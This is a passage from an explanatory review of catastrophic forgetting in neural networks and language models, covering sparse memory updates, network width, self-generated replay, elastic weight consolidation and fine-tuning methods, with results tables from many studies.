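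They tested the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and taught it two classes at a time. The network received no task labels, kept no old examples and had to choose among all ten classes. They trained it for 2,000 passes through each pair's data to encourage forgetting. With 10,000 hidden units, ten of them active at a time, the network reached a final accuracy of 71%. An ordinary network reached 21%, about the score for knowing only the last pair. Adding a penalty on changes to weights that mattered for earlier classes raised the sparse network's accuracy to 86%, while training on all ten classes at once gave 93%.

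Sparse activity alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. The table shows the results when Bricken and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a smaller version of the network with 1,000 hidden units.

| Version | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete design, plain gradient descent | 63 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 54 |
| Adam, a popular optimizer | 23 |
| Fixed number of active units from the start | 35 |
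| Incoming weights of unequal length | 20 |
| A bias on each hidden unit | 20 |
| A bias on each output unit | 20 |

Equal weight lengths and having no hidden bias (a constant added to a unit's input) give all units a similar chance of being among the most active. Without either of these constraints, the same few units are the most active on almost every input. Training on each new pair of classes then overwrites those units' weights, even though activity is as sparse as before. Gradually reducing the number of active units serves a similar purpose, because a unit that never becomes active never learns. An output bias causes a different problem by shifting the network's predictions toward the current classes, as in the class-incremental digit test.

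The result for Adam shows that a network's design is hard to separate from its training. Optimizers with momentum add a running average of past gradients to each step, so they keep changing units that are no longer active. The same sparse network therefore retained most of what it had learned under one update rule and almost nothing under another.

The task was also easier than the network's score suggests. Another network, trained in advance and then frozen, converted the photographs into lists of 256 features, and the sparse layer had already trained on ImageNet. Removing either aid changed the scores but not the ranking of the methods. But when Bricken and colleagues trained the sparse units together with the layers that supplied their input, many units stopped activating and the network forgot. They suspect that the features kept shifting as the earlier layers learned. Protecting the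 sparse layer's own weights doesn't prevent forgetting if the shared layers beneath it change.

### Sparse updates in a language model

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They replaced the usual feed-forward network in one of its 22 layers with a memory of one million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trained numbers. For each token (a word or part of a word), the layer forms four queries, finds the 32 slots whose keys best match each query, and outputs a weighted sum of their values.

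Each token reads only a tiny part of the memory, but a batch of text can read many thousands of slots. Some of these have general uses, such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues wanted to change only the slots specific to the new text, so they borrowed TF-IDF, a formula search engines use to find the words that best distinguish a document. The score of a slot is

(c/C) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

where c is the number of times the new batch reads the slot and C is the batch's total number of reads. B is the number of batches in a background sample of general web text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that read the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of the reads in a new batch. If nine background batches read the first slot and 999 read the second, the first scores about 4,600 times as high. Training then changes the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves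 everything else in the model fixed.

The model learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, training on a batch of paraphrases of a single fact at each step. Lin and colleagues compared sparse updates with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and with LoRA, which trains a small added set of weights and leaves the originals fixed. They measured forgetting with NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Scores fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse updates, although the model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse updates. Sparse updates also caused less forgetting than the other methods when the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, with 10,000 slots trainable at each step.

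The sparse memory did not prevent forgetting by itself. When training changed every slot that a batch read, the model learned about as much as it did with TF-IDF selection but forgot more. Choosing slots only by how often the new batch read them also caused more forgetting than TF-IDF did, especially when few slots were trainable. Full fine-tuning of the model with the memory layer caused far more forgetting than any of these methods. The architecture was the same in every case, so the differences come from which weights were trained.

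That choice depends on information about the old data. The background counts are a compact record of which slots the model uses for its existing knowledge. When Lin and colleagues took the counts from TriviaQA itself, the model forgot significantly more, because the formula no longer protected slots used for other kinds of text. The method meets the second requirement for retention by keeping usage counts from earlier training, as orthogonal gradient descent does by keeping gradients.

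A model that learns less will usually forget less, so comparisons of forgetting are fair only at similar levels of learning. Lin and colleagues therefore varied the step size, the number of trainable slots and the size of LoRA's added weights. Across these settings, the sparse method gave the best combinations of learning and retention. The headline figures still overstate the gap at lower levels of learning. They come from each method's best optimizer, which was AdamW (a variant of Adam) for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and plain gradient descent for sparse updates. In one setting with plain gradient descent, LoRA raised the score on the new facts from about 0.36 to 0.58, while the NaturalQuestions score fell by about a third, from 0.14 to 0.09. The sparse method scored above 0.7 on the new facts. It also forgot less when all three methods used AdamW, so its advantage did not depend entirely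 on the optimizer.

### Later tests of sparse updates

Lin and colleagues built the memory layer into the model before pretraining. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues instead added memory layers to an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They replaced the feed-forward networks in three of its layers, then trained the new memories on general conversations to repair the damage this caused. The model then learned trivia quickly through sparse updates and forgot little. Full fine-tuning made the model worse at mathematical problems but taught it few of the new facts. The researchers suggest that it needed more data or more steps. The comparison is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how much the model would have forgotten if full fine-tuning had taught it the facts.

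The same four researchers ran a more informative test in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They trained the model on 60,000 four-option medical exam questions and measured forgetting with TriviaQA and passages from Wikipedia. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Some versions of the memory replaced the original feed-forward networks, while others were added alongside them. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The KL rule selects the memory slots that contribute most to the divergence between the new batch's pattern of reads and the background pattern.

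| Method | Medical questions (%) | TriviaQA (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Replacement memory, KL rule | 35.4 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Added memory, TF-IDF rule | 34.6 | 25.5 | 12.8 |
| Added memory, KL rule | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Added memory with adjustable strength, KL rule | 37.8 | 22.3 | 13.1 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

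The sparse methods forgot less than LoRA and full fine-tuning, except where the memory replaced part of the original model, but they also learned less. Added memory with the KL rule gained 2.5 points on the medical questions, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. With Lin and colleagues' TF-IDF rule, the same design gained only 0.2 points, so its high retention is weak evidence that it prevents forgetting. Letting the model adjust the strength of the memory raised the gain under the KL rule to 3.4 points, but also increased the loss on TriviaQA from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Gupta and colleagues did not report how much LoRA or full fine-tuning had forgotten when each had gained 2.5 points, so it is unclear how much of the difference in forgetting would remain if the methods had learned the same amount.

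The replacement memory lost 7.7 points on TriviaQA while gaining only one on the medical questions. Some of that loss may come from removing parts of the original model rather than from learning the new task. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of sparse updates from that of installing the memory. Their results support the claim that local updates can reduce forgetting, but not the stronger claim that they do so without hindering learning.

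### Addition with a better-suited design

In *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, Ruiz-Garcia (2021) revisited McCloskey and Cohen's addition problems. McCloskey and Cohen's network had treated every sum as a separate pattern to memorize. Ruiz-Garcia built a network with 16 adjustable parameters that adds binary numbers one digit at a time, as people do on paper.

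At each position, the network receives a digit from each number and a carry from the previous position. Each of these three values can be 0 or 1, so there are eight cases. For each case, one parameter determines the digit to write and another determines the carry to pass on. For instance, when both digits are 1 and there is no carry, the network should learn to write 0 and carry 1. The parameters start at random values. During training, the carry can be a fraction, and the network blends the outputs for a carry of 0 and a carry of 1.

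Ruiz-Garcia trained the model for 2,000 steps on the ones facts and then for 2,000 steps on the twos facts, without returning to the ones. Training on the ones also greatly reduced the error on the twos, and training on the twos further reduced the error on the ones. The model learned every parameter except the two for the case in which both digits and the carry are 1, because no sum in either set needs them. The first sum that needs them is 3 + 3.

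In a harder test, the network trained on 200 random sums, one at a time, for 50 steps each. At first, learning one sum made it worse at others. Its errors on sums it had never seen then began to fall steadily, usually within about 1,000 steps. All 70 repetitions, with different starting values and sums, reached this stage, although the slowest took about 5,000 steps.

The network used ordinary gradient descent, with no replay, frozen weights or task labels. Sequential training on McCloskey and Cohen's two sets of facts therefore does not cause forgetting in every design. But the result is an imperfect counterexample to the claim that shared weights always cause forgetting. The two tasks share parameters, but each digit position uses only the parameters for its own case, so the design resembles a small lookup table applied repeatedly. Ruiz-Garcia also built the procedure for addition into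 the network, which had to learn only the contents of the table. No such procedure is known for most tasks that people want networks to learn.

### Wider networks

Making a network wider adds units to each layer but leaves the weights shared between tasks. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, trained networks on five sets of digits, each rotated by a different angle. Increasing the hidden layers from 32 to 2,048 units reduced average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. The wider network was slightly more accurate on each task just after learning it (96.6% compared with 95.5%), so it did not forget less by learning less. Widening also reduced forgetting on 20 tasks made from photographs, but adding layers either had no effect or increased forgetting.

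Lack of capacity does not explain why the narrow network forgot, because it reached 91.2% on the rotated digits with joint training, compared with 65.9% after sequential training. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the gradients of different tasks were closer to orthogonal in wider networks, which reduces interference. They also compared a linear model with a two-layer network that has no nonlinear step. Both can compute exactly the same functions, but on some pairs of tasks gradient descent causes forgetting only in the two-layer network.

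Other experiments on width gave conflicting results. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), forgetting hardly changed in three common types of image classifier when the number of parameters varied about tenfold. Wenger and colleagues later found that training for longer removed the benefit of width that Mirzadeh and colleagues had seen.

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, offer an explanation for the conflict. Under a common way of scaling the starting weights and outputs, a wider network's hidden features change less during training. This is called lazy training, and in the extreme case the network behaves like the linear models analyzed earlier. Under a different scaling, the features change by the same amount at any width. They trained networks both ways on CIFAR-10 classes learned in sequence. Widening the network reduced forgetting only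 under the first scaling, so the benefit came from the smaller changes to the features rather than the extra units. Longer training gives the features more time to change, which would explain Wenger and colleagues' result.

They measured forgetting as a share of what each network had first learned, so that networks with different accuracies could be compared fairly. They also varied how much the features could change. With joint training, more change always reduced errors. With sequential training, the best results came at about a tenth of the full amount of change, and forgetting rose sharply beyond that. The best amount was the same at every network width and was larger when the tasks were more alike.

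Even where width helps, *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) finds that each further increase helps less. The evidence comes from experiments with simple feed-forward networks and a theoretical analysis that relies on an unproved assumption about how far the weights move. Size may also matter in other kinds of model. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a robot-control model trained from scratch had a forgetting score of 0.110 with a vision component of about half a million parameters, and 0.063 with one of 80 million. The two components also had different designs, so size may not explain the whole difference.

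*The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* (2026) makes a much broader claim, that learning the weights alone is not enough to mitigate catastrophic forgetting when the data change. It proposes searching for a new architecture at each task and transferring the old knowledge into it. The claim about weights cannot hold for every network and every change of data, because orthogonal gradient descent solves both tasks in the two-weight model without changing its architecture, and Ruiz-Garcia's network improves on old sums while learning new ones with the same 16 parameters.

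## Experiments that keep the network and change its training

Many of the designs described so far reduce forgetting by having tasks share less of the network. If sharing itself caused forgetting, a network with an unchanged design would forget however it was trained. The simplest test is to keep the same network and data and change only the order of the examples.

### The same data in a different order

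Joint training let McCloskey and Cohen's network learn all its sums, and it has the same effect in larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 20 tasks, one after another. The tasks used digits with scrambled pixels, rotated digits, or photographs in groups of five classes. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over all 20 tasks after training.

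| Training | Old examples kept | Scrambled digits | Rotated digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | None | 44.4 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | None | 70.7 | 48.5 | 42.7 |
| Replay | One per class per task | 72.4 | 69.2 | 46.9 |
| Stable SGD | None | 80.1 | 70.8 | 59.9 |
| Replay with a connectivity penalty | One per class per task | 85.3 | 82.3 | 63.3 |
| Joint | All | 89.5 | 89.8 | 68.8 |

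Every row in a column uses the same network, so neither its size nor its weight sharing can by itself explain the gap between sequential and joint training. Stable SGD closes 56% to 79% of that gap without storing old examples or adding anything to the loss. It changes only ordinary settings such as the step size, the batch size and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Much of the gap in the first row therefore depends on settings that have nothing to do with the old tasks.

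The joint training here was a stricter control than usual. After the network had learned task 1, one copy trained on task 2 alone and another trained on tasks 1 and 2 together, with later tasks added to the mixture one at a time. Both copies started task 2 from the same weights, but only the first forgot task 1. Learning task 1 by itself had therefore not prevented the network from later finding weights that worked for both tasks.

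### How close the joint solution lies

Two settings of the weights are linearly connected if the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between them. In the two-weight model, the weights are (0.5, 0.5) after training on task A and (0, 0.5) after further training on task B, and the joint solution is (0, 1). The weights add up to 1 everywhere on the line from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), so task A stays correct. The first weight is 0 everywhere on the line from (0, 0.5) to (0, 1), so task B stays correct. On the direct line from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), task A's loss rises.

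In a linear model this has to happen, because the solutions of each task form a flat set. It isn't guaranteed in a deep network, but Mirzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in theirs. Low-loss lines connected the joint solution to both sequential solutions, while the loss on task 1 rose along the line between the sequential ones. Distance didn't explain the difference in forgetting. After five tasks, the sequential network had forgotten more than the joint network, even though its weights were closer to the task 1 solution. In the two-weight model, too, the sequential step is shorter (0.5) than the step to the joint solution (0.71).

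Direction matters more than distance because the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Near a solution of task 1, a small change d in the weights raises the task's loss by approximately

½ dᵀHd

where H, the Hessian, is a matrix that records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated the 50 most sharply curved directions for the first of the rotated-digit tasks. After five passes through the data, the change made by sequential training lay largely within these directions, and the change made by joint training was almost orthogonal to all of them. With 20 passes, both changes began in flat directions and sequential training still caused forgetting, because the curvature increased further along the path. A flat start is not enough.

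The result also requires both copies to start from the same weights and the tasks to share some structure, such as simple image features or consistent labels. When Mirzadeh and colleagues destroyed that structure, they could no longer find a joint solution linearly connected to the first task's solution. For related tasks, the connections held over sequences of 20 tasks, and sequences of 50 for scrambled digits. Training that penalized high loss along these linear paths reached 82.3% accuracy on rotated digits, compared with 69.2% for plain replay with the same small store of examples.

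### Elastic weight consolidation

Curvature can also protect old tasks without any stored examples. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how strongly the network's answers on the old task depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important weights close to their old values and lets those that mattered little change freely.

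The penalty treats each weight separately, so it ignores information about combinations of weights. In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally to task A, so F is 1 for each. With λ = 1, training on task B ends at (0.25, 0.5), where the output is 0.75 instead of 1 for task A and 0.25 instead of 0 for task B. Raising λ reduces the error on task A but increases it on task B, and no value of λ leads to (0, 1). A penalty based on the full matrix H would lead there, because it depends only on changes in the sum of the weights. But for a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries.

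This weakness may help explain why, in the table above, the method raised accuracy by 26 points on scrambled digits but by only two on rotated digits. How well such a penalty works depends heavily on the test, as it did with van de Ven and colleagues' paired digits.

### From random patterns to generated text

Replay mixes examples of the old task into training on the new one. In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed a version for cases where the old data are gone. He fed random inputs through the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input–output pairs, called pseudopatterns, with the new items. The pairs are samples of the function the network has learned, so training on them helps preserve that function.

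Pseudopatterns significantly reduced forgetting but did not work as well as real examples. The two-weight model illustrates a possible reason. After task A, it computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. If the two values of each random input are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error on the pseudopatterns is (w₁ − 0.5)² + (w₂ − 0.5)². Minimizing the sum of this error and task B's error gives weights of (0.25, 0.5), the same compromise that elastic weight consolidation reached. Random inputs preserve everything the network computes, including outputs that task A never trained and task B needs to change. If the pseudo-inputs had resembled task A's own input, (1, 1), training would have reached (0, 1).

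Good replay therefore needs realistic inputs as well as the network's old outputs for them. A language model can generate text like its training data because it learns to predict each token from the ones before it, but an image classifier learns only to label images and so cannot generate the inputs.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested how well this works. Before each round of new training, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate text. They then trained the model to minimize the loss on the new data plus λ times a replay loss on the generated text. The replay loss was either the usual next-token prediction loss or the KL divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and those of the model being trained. On self-generated text, both push the model in the same direction on average, but the KL divergence is less noisy because it uses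 the copy's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the token the copy sampled.

The simplest test used a model with 2 million parameters and four tasks on three-digit numbers: adding, reversing the digits, sorting the digits, and adding modulo 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits of the sum. With ordinary sequential training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. With self-generated replay, the same network learned all four tasks and forgot none, even though the model kept no old examples. However, each problem began with the name of its task, so the model never had to work out which operation to perform.

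In a larger test, Marek and colleagues took a model with 205 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. With full fine-tuning, the model learned the new material well but became worse at predicting the original kind of text. With LoRA, it learned less and forgot more. The model forgot least with the KL penalty, and text generated by the model worked as well as text from the original data.

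### Models with no room left

Replay can preserve old knowledge while a network learns something new only if the network has spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two models with 6 million parameters on mostly English text, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on about 17,000 (100 billion tokens in total). They then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, and the strength of the penalty only determined how much.

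Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model of this size can hold perhaps 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They also trained small models on mixtures of the two languages until the models stopped improving, and no mixture gave a low loss on both. Joint training has the same limit as sequential training here, so this result illustrates the weak claim that any finite memory must forget, but doesn't support the claim that shared weights always cause catastrophic forgetting.

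The heavily trained model was also better at predicting English before fine-tuning, so it had more to lose. A second comparison addresses this problem by using models of different sizes, all trained until they were equally good at predicting English. When fine-tuned to the same loss on Spanish, the larger models forgot less. With a weak penalty, every model reached the Spanish target but forgot severely, and with a strong penalty, the smallest models never reached it. In another experiment, on mathematical text, replay reduced forgetting much more than a larger model did. Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and training loss, and didn't measure how much information the weights held.

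### Smaller steps

Even without replay, the step size strongly affects forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. The models forgot least when the original training used large steps and the fine-tuning used small ones. Since all the models reached the same Spanish loss, the difference in forgetting can't be explained by some of them having learned less Spanish.

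Smaller steps make training slower, and below a certain size they stop reducing forgetting further, because halving the step size then doubles the number of steps and the weights follow nearly the same path. Small steps therefore reduce forgetting but don't eliminate it. With replay, the model could take large steps, reach the Spanish target much sooner and still forget little.

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, found that large training steps can harm both old and new learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of a Chinese task that asks for a writer's stance on a topic, then measured what share of its earlier correct answers on four unrelated tests it had kept. At a step size of 10⁻⁷, the model gained 12.0 points on the new task and kept 97% of its old correct answers. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, it gained 9.7 points and kept 82%. At 10⁻⁵, it lost 2.1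 points on the new task and kept only 33%. The new-task results did not change smoothly between these settings, and each comes from only two runs, but the share of old correct answers kept fell steadily across all five step sizes.

### Replay in larger language models

Most of Marek and colleagues' models had fewer than 50 million parameters. Their largest test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model of about a billion parameters whose training data are not public. They taught it Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge.

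Marek and colleagues prompted the model with only the marker that opens a text, instead of the usual question, and it produced text like that of its original training, including the title of a medical trial, a piece about Cinderella and the start of a Python program. A KL penalty on either this text or public text from another model's training data almost eliminated forgetting. But training the model to predict the public text in the usual way caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. On this evidence, replay must preserve the model's own behavior. Marek and colleagues suggest that predicting the public text required the model to learn a second new kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only required it to keep its predictions as they were.

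Cho and colleagues tested whether the protection extends to abilities that are not replayed. They had Qwen3-4B generate questions and answers for four familiar tests, mixed these into training on the Chinese task, and measured accuracy on four other tests. Average accuracy on those other tests fell by 4.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning but rose by 1.1 points with self-generated replay. The model learned the new task equally well either way. When only one familiar test was replayed, average accuracy still fell by 4.0 points.

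However, stable averages can hide losses. In a separate run on medical questions without replay, average accuracy on the four tests rose by 0.05 points, but 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Replay also leaves fewer new examples to learn from when the amount of training is fixed. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical examples with replay, the largest drop on any of the four tests shrank from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the gain on medical questions fell from 1.2 to 0.5 points.

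Long sequences of tasks are harder. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B through LoRA on 15 language tasks, one after another, with 1,000 examples each. The average final score was 36.0 with plain sequential training, 44.8 with elastic weight consolidation and 65.1 when the model also replayed 20 stored examples per task. Training on all the tasks together scored 77.8. Their method raised the replay score to 69.4 by spacing reviews at growing intervals, as people do with flashcards, and measuring those intervals by how far the weights have moved instead of by the number of steps. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a scheduler that also chooses which examples to review, since the model retains some after one review and quickly forgets others.

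The gap to joint training was larger in *In-Cell Learning* (2026), where a language model learned facts from six bodies of text in turn. It recalled 12.6% of the facts without replay, about a fifth of what joint training achieved, and 31.0% with replay, about half. The amount of replay stayed roughly the same as the old material grew, so each old sentence was replayed about twelve times during training on the second body of text but only about twice during the sixth.

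Sometimes a small amount of replay is enough. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a model that had practiced mathematics on repeated copies of the same solutions, which left its skill fragile. Without replay, further training caused an extra loss of 13.1 points. When the model's earlier training texts made up 6.25% of each batch, the extra loss was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The further training was fairly gentle, and harsher training might need more replay.

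### Whether replay changes the question

A skeptic may reply that replay evades the problem, because training is no longer sequential once the data includes examples of the old task. On this view, replay's success is not evidence that a network can learn things one after another.

Replaying all the old data is joint training with a delay, so it doesn't settle the narrower question of whether shared weights can retain a task once its data are gone. Replaying a small store of real examples doesn't settle this either, because some of the old data remain.

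Self-generated replay is harder to dismiss. Each training step still combines old and new material, but the model generates the old material itself. In Marek and colleagues' four-task test, a frozen copy of the same shared weights, which had learned the tasks in sequence, generated it. Training needs memory for only that one extra copy, however many tasks came before, and the copy can be deleted afterward. The result is therefore a counterexample to the narrower claim, at least for tasks that a model can both perform and generate. It doesn't conflict with the lower bounds on memory, which concern the hardest collections of tasks, and the overtrained model shows what happens when memory is short.

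Marek and colleagues tested this counterexample on only four simple tasks in a row. Errors in the generated examples could build up over a longer sequence, since each copy learns partly from the one before. A network that cannot generate its own inputs needs another source for them. The experiments also confirm that ordinary sequential training causes forgetting, because the forgetting returns as soon as the loss no longer includes replay.

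### The path to a joint solution

Replay includes old tasks in the training objective, but the network can still temporarily lose old abilities during training. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested networks throughout training instead of only at the end of each task. Even with replay, accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply at the start of a new one and then recovered, a pattern called the stability gap. When the new task begins, the network answers the old examples almost perfectly, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The new examples therefore determine the first updates, and the old ones start to influence training only after the network's answers to them have become worse.

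Storing more examples doesn't solve this. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found the same drop when the network trained on all the old data alongside the new. Even in the two-weight model, joint training on tasks A and B in very small steps from (0.5, 0.5) lowers the output for task A from 1 to about 0.86 before bringing it back to 1. Gradient descent doesn't follow the straight path to (0, 1), which would have kept that output at 1 throughout.

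Accuracy can also drop without a change of task. *Chunking* (2023) divided sets of photographs into ten parts with the same mix of classes and trained a network on one part at a time. In nearly every test, accuracy dropped suddenly when the network moved to a new part. The paper suggests that the network had adapted too closely to the previous part. These temporary drops come from the path gradient descent takes, even when both the network and the loss function can support every task.

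### Data that come back

In life and in many uses of AI, old material returns without planned rehearsal. In linear models, forgetting provably shrinks over time when tasks return, whether in a fixed cycle or at random. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues looked for the same effect in nonlinear networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022). They built sequences of 500 to 1,000 tasks, drew a few classes at random for each task, and always tested the network on all the classes. With two of ten classes in each task, a given class returns every five tasks on average.

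Over the first few tasks, the network seemed able to recognize only the current classes, as in the usual short tests. Over hundreds of tasks, its accuracy on handwritten digits rose to about 99%, roughly the level of joint training. Accuracy also rose steadily on five harder sets of images and in several types of network. Lesort and colleagues used no replay and no penalty, but they made the result more reliable by removing momentum and by not adjusting the outputs for classes absent from the current data. The second change prevents the damage to the output layer that makes it hard to tell all the classes apart.

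How often a class appeared clearly limited accuracy. In one test, Lesort and colleagues drew ten of 100 classes for each task but made some classes much more common than others. The table gives percent accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks.

| Share of tasks that include the class | Narrowest network | 16 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 41.4 | 45.9 |
| 1% to 10% | 15.4 | 32.0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.2 | 1.6 |
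| Less than 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Extra width helped most with moderately frequent classes, while the networks forgot almost everything about the rare ones. Recurrence therefore works like a weak form of joint training. It protects what returns soon enough, but leaves open whether a network can retain something it is trained on only once. Shorter training on each task did not always help. Accuracy rose with more training at first, because the network learned more than it forgot, and fell only when training went on too long.

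Repeating a task can also bring little benefit. *NeuMoSync* (2026) repeated one task at every third position in the sequence, while all the others appeared only once. Existing methods improved only slightly at the repeated task each time it returned, while the paper's own method kept improving. The test measured accuracy after two fresh passes through the returning data, so it shows how well the networks relearned the task, not how much they had retained between repeats.

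### Practice that makes forgetting slower

In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) trained a network to answer yes-or-no questions about pictures of four or five objects, such as whether any object was red. They introduced ten questions one at a time. Half of each round's training examples concerned the newest question, and the other half were divided equally among the earlier ones. A round ended when the network reached 95% accuracy on every question so far. The same network could learn all 30 of the study's questions when trained on them together, so it had enough capacity.

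At the start of each round, Davidson and Mozer copied the weights and trained the copy on the new question alone. This made it possible to measure forgetting without rehearsal, in the same network, after different amounts of earlier practice. They described accuracy on an old question after t batches of new training as

0.5 + 0.5α exp(−βt)

where 0.5 is the score for guessing, α is the strength of the memory at the start and β is the rate of forgetting. The more rounds of practice a question had received, the lower β was. The amount of retraining needed to bring an old question back to 95% also shrank with each round, and by the last rounds the first question needed hardly any.

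An experiment with only two tasks would overstate how much this network forgets. Learning the second question severely disrupted the first, but learning later questions did much less damage. When successive questions concerned different properties, such as color and then shape, even the second question caused almost no disruption. Weight sharing alone cannot explain these differences, because the network shared its weights in the same way throughout while its training history changed. However, the questions were closely related and all used the same kind of picture, so the network never had to process anything wholly unfamiliar.

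### Recovery before the data return

In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 100 news articles. They trained it for ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next, and went through all of them five times in the same order.

On the first pass, the loss on article 1 fell while the model trained on it, then rose as the model trained on the others. On the second pass, the loss rose only until about article 60 and then began to fall. Before seeing article 1 again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the other articles on every pass, the loss on article 1 kept rising until the model returned to it.

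The articles were unrelated and never appeared together in one input, so the model could not have learned from the text that one follows another. The explanation seems to be that training makes neighbors in the cycle more alike inside the network. Yang and colleagues built a small model in which some weights adapt to each task immediately and others change slowly. When the cycle moves to a new task, the fast weights still suit the previous one, and the slow weights shift the new task's representation toward the previous task's. Over many cycles, neighbors move closer together and the tasks form a ring. Training on articles 98, 99 and 100 then moves the weights back toward values that suit article 1. In Pythia, too, the weights of the last layer traced a spiral, with one turn per pass through the articles. Training on an article also helped the one before it almost as much as the one after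 it, which is expected if neighbors become more alike but not if the model had learned to predict the next article.

The effect was weak in a model with 160 million parameters and much stronger in one with 410 million. It also appeared in large models that started from random weights, so it doesn't depend entirely on pretraining. The effect has a practical benefit. From the second pass on, the billion-parameter model's loss on each article, measured just before training on it, averaged 1.03 when the articles came in a fixed order and 1.51 when they were shuffled.

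Both orders used the same articles, the same network and the same number of steps, with nothing in the loss function to protect earlier articles, so the order of training alone made the difference. Yang and colleagues tested the network only on the articles it had trained on, and their small model does not explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in image classifiers. The recovery was also partial, because in the middle of each cycle the network still did worse on an article than just after learning it, although this drop became smaller as the cycles continued.

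## Fine-tuning of large pretrained models

A large language model uses one set of weights for grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming. Developers almost always fine-tune it before release, usually without most of the original data. If sharing weights were enough to cause catastrophic forgetting, the model should lose much of what it had learned each time it is fine-tuned.

How much a pretrained model forgets during fine-tuning can depend on how it is trained. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve arithmetic puzzles by training it on correct solutions from a larger model. In a conversation test, the model's replies beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before this training and never afterwards. When the same model learned the puzzles through reinforcement learning instead, its replies still beat GPT-4's 42.0% of the time, and it learned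 the puzzles better.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that a person or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is called on-policy training because the model learns from its own current outputs. The table shows how many percentage points each method gained on the new task and lost, on average, on other tasks. A negative loss means that the average score on other tasks improved.

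| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
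| Qwen 7B, puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The models learned less about following instructions from reinforcement learning, which might explain part of its advantage on that task. Learning less can't explain its advantage on the puzzles, where the models learned more and forgot nothing.

### Retention at equal performance

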